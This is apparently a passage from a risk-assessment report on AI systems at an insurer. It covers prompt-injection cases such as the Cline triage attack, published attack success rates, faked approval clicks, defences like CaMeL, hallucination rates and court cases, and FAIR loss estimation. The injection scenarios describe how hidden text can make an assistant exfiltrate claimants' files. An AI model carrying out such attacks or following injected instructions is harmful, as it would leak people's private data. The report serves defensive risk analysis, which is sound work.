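A firm reviewing its own system could easily miss this route. Copilot could not send email by itself, so from a list of its tools it would have seemed unable to send data out. Calder should also check what happens to the assistant's answers after the model writes them, including whether the handler's screen loads pictures from outside.

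### Attacks by real adversaries

Demonstrations are much easier to find than real attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within about ten days in July 2026. These findings show what an attacker could do, but criminals may have easier ways to make money.

At least two cases in early 2026 involved real attackers. In February, someone published a tampered version of Cline, a coding agent, that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers. About a week earlier, security researcher Adnan Khan had disclosed that Cline used an AI system to sort bug reports, and that anyone could inject instructions into that system by filing a report. An attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. By Khan's account, the attacker had found his test of this method and used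 the same method against Cline. About 4,000 people downloaded the tampered version in roughly eight hours. The harm was limited because OpenClaw is legitimate, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

The other case, the theft of METR's API key in March, was a direct injection. The Cline case is closer to Calder's situation because Calder also invites strangers to send in text that an AI system will read.

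More attacks may follow. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents this way.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

AI developers publish some success rates in system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives the rates below for several kinds of work. "Injection filters" are extra software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

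| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection filters | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not part of the test |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on these scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
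| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Fixed attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0%, with a second filter on the model's actions |

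One model therefore has success rates from zero to 57%, and the quality of the attacker explains much of the range. The range is even wider for Claude Opus 5 without filters, against which the first coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but worse against the second. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. The rise from zero to 90.93% in half a year reflects harder tests, not a decline in Anthropic's models.

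Even a benchmark with the same name can change. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a 2.0% chance that an attacker would get past Opus 5 within 15 attempts on the public benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and switched on classifiers that pass some requests to an older model.

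Those classifiers look for dangerous requests about hacking. In the harder coding test, they sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the coding tests was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, since the classifiers had probably removed the requests that looked most like attacks. A customer should therefore ask which model will answer.

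The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. With filters on, the first coding attacker succeeded in only 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have led to at least one success in about 98% of scenarios. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, and an average rate may be far too high or far too low for Calder, depending on which scenarios its assistant resembles.

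Comparisons between developers are most reliable within a single test. On the September benchmark, the most robust model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the attacks, which makes the result more credible than a developer's own test. However, Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

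Newer models are usually, but not always, better at resisting injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Calder therefore can't assume that its supplier's next update will improve its protection against injection.

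A model that scores zero on a prompt injection test may still be vulnerable. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios. In Anthropic's September browsing test, again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with "auto mode", which combines injection filters with a check on the model's actions, but 2.09% of attempts succeeded without these safeguards. Fable 5.1's zero comes from 1,100 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and higher still against an attacker who develops new attacks for the current model.

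Anthropic points out that its automated attackers train on the exact scenarios and that nobody notices their failed attempts, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Calder's assistant gives real attackers some of these advantages because it answers routine emails automatically. A fraudster can send a message, study the reply and try again under another name. Converting any of these rates into a yearly likelihood would also require estimating how many people will try.

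### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | Guarantee | Cost in usefulness | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | None, though attacks succeed less often | Small, but the model may ignore a legitimate request | New wording and persistent attackers |
| Detection filters | None, though attacks succeed less often | False alarms and some delay | Attacks that look like ordinary text |
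| Human approval | A chosen action can't run without consent, if the software enforces this | Staff time | Hurried or forged consent, and leaks that need no approval |
| Restricted permissions | The system can't exceed its access, whatever the model writes | Loss of features that need wide access | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Separating planning from untrusted data | Outside text can't add steps to the plan | Set-up work, and some tasks become impossible | False content inside permitted steps, and badly written rules |

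A model trained to ignore every request in an email would be useless to an insurer, because claimants' emails are full of instructions and most of them are legitimate. For example, a claimant may ask Calder to write to her daughter while she is in hospital. The model therefore has to judge which requests to follow, and an attacker can try to sound like the daughter. Developers also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft calls its version "spotlighting" and combines it with a detection product, Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

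Filters vary so much in effectiveness that their presence on a supplier's feature list means little. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Its old safeguards reduced the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Against the stronger coding attacker, filters cut the rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword a sentence.

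A filter on actions can also block attempts to stop an attack. In August 2026, Willison described a test in which auto mode allowed a malware process to start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it. One reader pointed out that the website in that test had not injected any instructions, but the same thing could happen after an injection. Filters and logs are more dependable for detecting attacks than for stopping them. An attacker usually needs several tries, so David C recommends watching for failed tool requests, which can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

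If a handler spent one minute approving each of the 40,000 letters the assistant sends in a year, Calder would need about 670 hours. The handler would probably stop reading carefully after the first few hundred harmless letters. Approval, even when a regulator requires it, prevents this kind of loss only if the person approving can see what the assistant is about to send and to whom.

Approval also depends on the software that records it. Constantin reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome. The extension required a click from the user before running certain built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another extension could therefore fake the click and make Claude read the user's email. In EchoLeak, the user had no action to approve, because loading an image sent the data out.

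Restricted permissions are the most reliable protection Calder could introduce quickly. David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a claimant's email could then open only that claimant's file and reply only to the address on the claim. The rule would severely restrict general-purpose agents. The Record notes that its author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". But it would restrict Calder's assistant very little, because the assistant needs only one record to reply to a claimant.

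It would limit the coding agent more, because that agent reads web pages written by strangers and has to change software to be useful. Willison endorses isolating such agents by running them in a sandbox (an environment cut off from the rest of the computer), limiting their network connections and keeping credentials out of their reach. An injected instruction could still make the agent write a subtle fault into the code it is allowed to change, so a developer has to review the result.

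### CaMeL and the separation of planning from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses software outside the model to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. Suppose a claims handler asks the system to summarise an attachment and send the summary to the claimant. One model sees only her request and writes a short program to open the attachment, summarise it, look up the address on the claim and send the summary. A second model reads the attachment and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before using a tool. One rule might be that details from a claim file may go only to the address on that claim.

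If the attachment contains an instruction to collect other people's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that opens them. This protection works every time, however persuasive the text is. In AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

The guarantee is limited. Hidden text can still distort the summary, so CaMeL would not stop the claimant with the doctored invoice. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets summaries go to any address would permit the theft. The design works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on the outside text, such as "do whatever this email asks".

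When Calder's assistant answers an email by itself, nobody inside the company makes the request, so the first model would still have to plan from the stranger's own words. Calder's developers could instead write one fixed program for claimants who ask how their claim is going, and pass all other emails to a handler. This gives up some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive, but most of these emails ask the same question anyway.

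### Calder's injection scenario

The fraudster files a small claim so that Calder will read his doctored attachment. All three conditions for data theft are present, and Calder's existing controls were designed for other problems. The head of claims owns this scenario because she decides which files the assistant may open and whether it may write to addresses that aren't on the claim. IT owns the changes to the account and the email tool, and the supplier is responsible for its filters, but neither can decide how much of the assistant's convenience Calder should give up.

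> When a handler asks for a summary of a new claim, the claims assistant could follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an attachment, search for other claimants' files and email them to the fraudster. This would disclose about 300 medical reports, and Calder would have to pay for an investigation, customer notices, compensation and possibly a fine. It could happen if the model and the supplier's filters both fail to reject the hidden text, because the assistant's account can open every file, its email tool accepts any address and nobody reviews the message. The filter for bank details would not prevent this, and the log would help only afterwards. The head of claims is accountable.

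## When does a false AI output become a business loss?

A false AI output becomes a business loss when a person or program relies on it, no check catches it, and the resulting action is expensive to reverse. Suppose Calder Mutual's claims assistant drafts a letter that cites a nonexistent flood exclusion. The draft causes no loss until a handler sends it and the claimant, believing she has no cover, cancels the builder and lets the damp spread. An attacker can also cause a false output, as with the doctored repair invoice, but most false outputs are responses to questions asked in good faith.

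### Why models produce false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. The paper proves that a well-trained model should still make certain kinds of error even if every sentence in that text is true.

The proof compares producing text with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Any model that produces text can also do the easier task, because a tester can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. If the tester uses a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, the two tasks are related as follows:

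> error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a false statement, and the misjudgement rate is how often it fails the validity test. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is usually small after pretraining. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state false ones at a rate at least about twice its misjudgement rate.

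Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model must have seen each one, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Calder's policy terms are facts of this kind. A model may have read thousands of home insurance policies but never Calder's, so if it answers from memory, it will probably give an exclusion typical of other policies.

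In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model and measure it with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

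Human feedback adds to the incentive because people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so the model learns to sound sure. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in a review of the causes. The model may therefore be more likely to say yes to a claimant who writes "I assume you'll pay for the hotel."

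The same review describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. This limit matters less to Calder because its letters answer a narrow range of questions and the assistant can decline to answer. Evidence also suggests that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. How often a model hallucinates therefore depends partly on what its developer rewards, and the large differences between current models seem to support this.

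### Four kinds of wrong answer

Calder's assistant can get a letter about flood cover wrong in several ways. It can invent an exclusion or misread a real one, for instance by applying a clause about garden sheds to a kitchen. It can leave out the deadline for sending receipts, even when everything the letter does say is true. It can also quote last year's excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays), which was correct until January.

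Published error rates mostly measure inventions and misreadings. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. It excludes errors that arise because a search returned the wrong document or the training data was out of date. Checking a letter claim by claim also can't reveal a missing deadline, because there is no claim to check. So a model with an excellent published score could still send many letters that cost Calder money.

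Sources differ on which type of error is more common. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors in US court filings, in which 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in research questions. With web search on, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 7.0% of its claims but misreported the content for 29.5%. The results probably differ because a judge can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, while a misreading may go unnoticed.

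### Error rates in 2026

Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding, many on obscure points. A second model, acting as the user, asked two follow-up questions, and an automated judge opened the cited sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and lets models decline to answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often five models name software packages that don't exist, using about 40,000 responses from each.

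| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, medical guidelines | Claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them | Claude Opus 4.5: 85.6% without web search, 29.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning: 74.0% and 48.8% |
| HalluHard, legal cases | The same | Claude Opus 4.5: 44.8% and 33.0%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning: 33.5% and 35.6% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4% |
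| Software packages | Named packages that don't exist | From 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) |

The percentages have different denominators, so they aren't comparable across rows. The 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, means that when the model fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 4% of the time and otherwise declines or gives a partial answer. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had both the highest accuracy yet recorded, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the remaining questions, so it was wrong on about 24% of all questions.

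Refusals can reverse a ranking of models. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among the packages it named, but the lowest share of responses containing one (2.15%). It refused almost a third of the requests, and a refusal can't contain an invented package.

The difficulty of the question matters at least as much. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has an error rate of about 1% on an older test of well-documented subjects, while GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on their own test. They also found that models often declined to answer questions about things the researchers had made up, but guessed when asked about real, obscure ones. Calder's policy wording is also real and obscure, so a model may guess at it too.

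Errors can also build up over a conversation. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. Calder's assistant could similarly repeat its own earlier mistake in a long email thread.

The models in HalluHard are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better, since the average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% to 58.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Models have improved much less on invented packages, where the best of the five has almost exactly the same rate as the best model of 2024. Calder can't derive an error rate for its letters from any of these figures, so it has to check a sample of its own letters.

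### From a wrong answer to a payment

The path from a false output to a loss has four parts, as one letter can show. The assistant drafts a reply saying that the policy pays for a hotel during flood repairs, which is false. The handler relies on the draft instead of opening the policy. Her review is the only check, and it misses the mistake. The claimant gets the letter and books a hotel for three months. Until the claimant books, Calder can correct the mistake with an apology and a second letter, but after that either Calder or the claimant has to pay for the hotel.

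A program can also rely on the output. If Calder's payment software took the settlement figure straight from the assistant's summary, it could send the money before anyone read the figure.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents each step from a false AI output to a business loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the journey. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

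Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was misleading and made negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

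The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada never produced the terms it relied on. Air Canada also didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a language model, though that makes little difference to who pays. The sum is small, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. If a thousand customers had a claim like Moffatt's, the damages would exceed C$650,000.

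### Court filings

The longest record of false AI outputs that people relied on comes from court cases. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of these cases, which held 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall.

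The real fall may be smaller, because the counts for recent quarters may still grow. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, recorded 2,184 cases on the database's page as of 10 October. Charlotin had therefore added 150 cases in about six weeks, more than the 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so some of them must be older decisions. Vaquill also counted 361 US cases involving lawyers in 2026 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025. In Canada, a separate database had 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

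None of these counts is an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Nobody knows how many filings with false citations went unnoticed, or how many people used AI without trouble.

Most cases cost the offender little. Langham (2026) reports 524 US cases in 2025, of which 97 led to a monetary sanction and 59 to a disciplinary referral. In the US cases involving lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204.38. These figures include both fines and legal fees but exclude the harm to the client, which can be much greater.

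In a trademark case in New York, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did a later filing. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

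Judges can also fail to catch false AI output before it takes effect. A law clerk in Mississippi used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people, and the court issued it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later injunction in the case and gave the case to another judge.

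### A paid report and invented software

Deloitte's Australian firm produced a report for the government's employment department that cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). The original was dated 4 July 2025, and a corrected version replaced it on 26 September, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce the report. The department told CFO Dive that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, or roughly 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000. The refund doesn't include the cost of correcting the report or the damage to Deloitte's reputation, though the Basel definition of operational risk excludes reputational damage.

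Invented software packages can cause a different kind of loss. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. If a model suggests a name that doesn't exist, the download normally fails and the programmer loses little time. But if an attacker has already registered that name and filled the package with malware, the programmer downloads the malware. The attacker has to predict which names models will invent, but many of these names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented packages and repeated each prompt ten times. They found that 43% of the invented names came up every time.

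The security researcher Bar Lanyado tried this by uploading an empty package under a name that models kept suggesting. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The package harmed no one, but the downloads show that people and programs rely on these names. The risk is greater if Calder's coding agent can install packages without asking, because no person reads the name first. Calder can prevent this with fairly little effort by using ordinary software to allow only packages from an approved list.

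### How well do people catch AI errors?

In most of these cases, someone could have checked the output and didn't. Experiments suggest that people miss errors even when they are paying attention.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

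In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed a business problem for which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer, and gave it to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had GPT-4. A short training session on the tool did not help.

Both experiments are older than today's models, and the first didn't use a language model. The radiologists also had to judge difficult images, whereas a handler can look up the policy. But 30% of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms were wrong, while Calder's handlers would see perhaps one bad letter in 200, and people find it hard to stay alert for errors that rare.

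Careful checking is possible but slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims in answers to research questions, which took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim. The students still disagreed on 7.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. Checking an insurance letter should be quicker, because the handler doesn't have to understand an academic paper first.

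A text can still contain errors after a reviewer finds some. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

### Calder's 60 wrong letters

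Calder's assistant drafts a reply to each of the 60,000 claims emails that arrive in a year. Suppose 0.5% of the drafts contain a material error, the same rate as in the earlier sample of 1,000 letters. An error is material if it could change what the claimant does or what Calder pays. Suppose also that handlers review every draft and miss 20% of these errors.

> 60,000 letters × 0.5% = 300 letters with a material error
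>
> 300 letters × 20% missed = 60 wrong letters sent

The calculation only multiplies its inputs, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect. For example, halving any one leaves 30 wrong letters. The most important input is therefore the one whose true value could be furthest from Calder's estimate.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Wrong letters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
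| Letters | 60,000 | 55,000 to 65,000 | 55 to 65 |
| Share with a material error | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% | 19 to 140 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 20% | 5% to 80% | 15 to 240 |

Calder knows the number of letters from its mail system. The range for the error rate is the 95% confidence interval for five errors in 1,000 letters, and a larger sample would narrow it. The miss rate has the widest range because nobody at Calder has measured it. Its upper end comes from the least experienced radiologists, and its lower end is a guess about handlers who have plenty of time.

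Calder's current arrangement is close to the bad end of that range. The assistant sends 40,000 of the letters without review, so all of the roughly 200 bad ones estimated earlier go out. If errors are equally common in all letters, handlers miss another 20 in the 20,000 drafts they read. That makes the overall miss rate 73%, compared with 20% for the reviewed drafts alone. The unreviewed letters answer simpler questions and probably contain fewer errors, but Calder should sample them separately before relying on that assumption.

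The inputs can also affect one another. If a better model halved the error rate to 0.25%, but handlers then checked less carefully and missed 40% of errors, Calder would still send 60 wrong letters. A wrong letter does not always cause a loss, because some claimants will ignore it or notice the mistake.

### Which controls help

Retrieval works best at preventing invented sources. In the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's faulty references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Misreadings fell less, especially for GPT-5.2, which still misreported the content in 51.6% of its claims. On legal questions, search didn't help GPT-5.2. Specialised legal research tools that use retrieval also hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Retrieval can also cause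 outdated answers if the search finds an old policy. Calder should have the software, rather than the model, select the policy by its number and the date of the damage.

A source check compares the output with the document it cites. The simplest version doesn't need a language model. Calder could require each statement about cover to quote a clause, and block the letter if the quotation doesn't appear in the claimant's policy. This would catch every invented clause. In LawDistrict's figures, 73% of the errors were false citations or false quotations, which a simple look-up might have caught. It would not have caught the 26% that misrepresented a real case, and it can't detect a missing deadline.

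Letting the assistant refuse prevents errors but gives handlers more work. If it passed 10% of its drafts to handlers and each draft took them ten minutes, Calder would spend 1,000 hours a year on them. That is worthwhile only if those drafts contain a large share of the errors. Refusal also seems to work better for short questions than for letters, since Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often in short answers than in long ones.

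A second model can check the first one's work, but how well it does so depends on what it can read. The automated judge in HalluHard opened the full sources and agreed with the human checkers on 87.9% of judgements about content, not far below the 92.5% on which the two humans agreed. An older method that read only search snippets reached 81.8%. These figures come from only ten answers and measure agreement, not the share of errors caught. AI review can fail badly when nobody compares the text with the sources, as the New York lawyer's three rounds of it did. At Calder, the second model should receive both the policy and the letter and be told to list any conditions the letter leaves out. This would make it one of the few controls that can find omissions.

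Proper human review takes a lot of staff time. If each letter contained three statements that took five minutes each to check, reviewing 60,000 letters a year would take 15,000 hours, the work of about nine full-time staff. Calder could reduce this considerably by showing the relevant clause beside each statement and sending handlers only the letters that discuss cover or money. A handler who has 30 seconds per letter adds little protection, and her approval may make others feel safer than they should.

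Limits on what the assistant may promise are the most dependable control, because they don't require anyone to notice an error. Software can enforce the ban on promising payment better than the system prompt does, by letting the assistant send only a fixed sentence with the claim's status filled in from the claims system. A handler would then have to deal with any letter about cover. Calder would lose some convenience, but its unreviewed letters could no longer contain an invented clause. A disclaimer that the assistant may be wrong is a poor substitute, since the tribunal in Moffatt's case didn't expect customers to double-check what the company told them.

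### Calder's hallucination scenario

Questions about cover already go to a handler, so this scenario happens only if the handler misses the error. The head of claims owns the scenario because she decides which statements the assistant may draft and how much time handlers have to check them. IT owns the software that selects the policy and compares quotations.

When a claimant asks whether her policy pays for a hotel during flood repairs, the claims assistant could draft a reply that wrongly promises to pay, based on an invented clause or an old version of the policy. If the handler approves the draft without opening the policy and the claimant books a long stay, Calder may have to pay for the hotel or compensate her. It would also have to find and correct other letters with the same error. The assistant's instruction not to promise payment would not reliably prevent this, and handlers might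 miss one error in five, or many more when they are busy. The head of claims is accountable.

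## How can the likelihood and cost of a scenario be estimated?

An assessor can estimate a scenario's likelihood and cost by giving one range for how often it causes a loss in a year and another for how much each loss costs. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to estimate what the scenario might cost in an average year and in a bad one. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but the inputs are much harder to estimate, especially how often someone will attack and whether several safeguards can fail together.

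### Splitting a loss into parts

The best-known method for estimating likelihood and cost is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the security executive Jack Jones developed in the 2000s. Its terms for these are loss event frequency and loss magnitude, and it breaks each into smaller parts that are easier to estimate.

Loss event frequency is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the share that succeed. The number of attempts depends on how often possible attackers come across the system and how likely they are to act. Suppose 200 fraudsters email claims to Calder Mutual each year and one in ten hides instructions in an attachment, so Calder receives 20 hostile emails a year. The share that succeed, which FAIR calls "susceptibility", depends on the attacker's skill relative to the strength of the controls. If 2% of the hostile emails make the claims assistant send out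 other people's files, the loss event frequency is 0.4 a year, or two thefts every five years. These inputs are all assumptions, because Calder hasn't measured any of them.

Loss magnitude has a primary part, which the event itself causes, and a secondary part, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators and courts. For the theft of 300 medical reports, Calder might assume these costs:

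| Cost | Part | Assumed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Primary | $200,000 |
| Customer notices and a helpline | Secondary | $50,000 |
| Compensation, 300 people at $1,500 each | Secondary | $450,000 |
| Fine | Secondary | $300,000 |
| Total | | $1,000,000 |

The main benefit of the breakdown is that different people can check different lines. Calder's lawyers, for example, know more about compensation than its IT department does. The breakdown also suggests a range for the cost of the theft, from $250,000 if nobody claims compensation and the regulator doesn't impose a fine, to possibly $4 million if there is a group lawsuit and a large fine.

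Some AI failures are hard to count as loss events. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes a 2023 conference session in which Brandon Sloane of Meta called it an open question whether an offensive joke by an AI system is a loss event for every person who sees it. Calder has a similar problem with its estimated 60 wrong letters a year, because many claimants will ignore them. It could count only the letters that lead to a payment or a complaint.

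The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* applies the method to generative AI in five steps: identify the sources of risk, write scenarios, quantify them, find what drives them, and compare treatments. Lebo, who created the playbook, lists five sources: shadow AI, building a model, hosting a model, using a supplier-managed model, and active cyber attack. For an attack, one driver might be how often staff with access to sensitive data click on phishing links.

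The playbook's sample estimates a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is $250,000 a year, although in any given year the company would lose either nothing or $5 million. The sample gives no range for the probability or the cost. It also incorrectly describes ChatGPT as an open-source model. This matters because a company can run an open-source model on its own computers, which would not disclose anything to an outside provider.

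### The chance of at least one theft

A frequency of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of a theft, because some years could have two. If each of the 20 hostile emails independently has a 98% chance of failing, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

> 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Calder could try to replace the assumed 2% with a test result. Suppose it tries 300 malicious attachments and none works. Entering zero would be a mistake, because if the true success rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the tests rule out only rates above about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly this limit.) At that limit, with 20 hostile emails a year, the yearly chance of a theft is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, which is roughly one theft every five or six years.

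Both calculations assume that real emails resemble the tests and that each has the same independent chance of success. The chance does not stay the same if the attacker adapts. If a fraudster studies each reply and raises his chance of success by one percentage point with each email, from 2% on the first to 21% on the twentieth, the chance that at least one works is about 92%.

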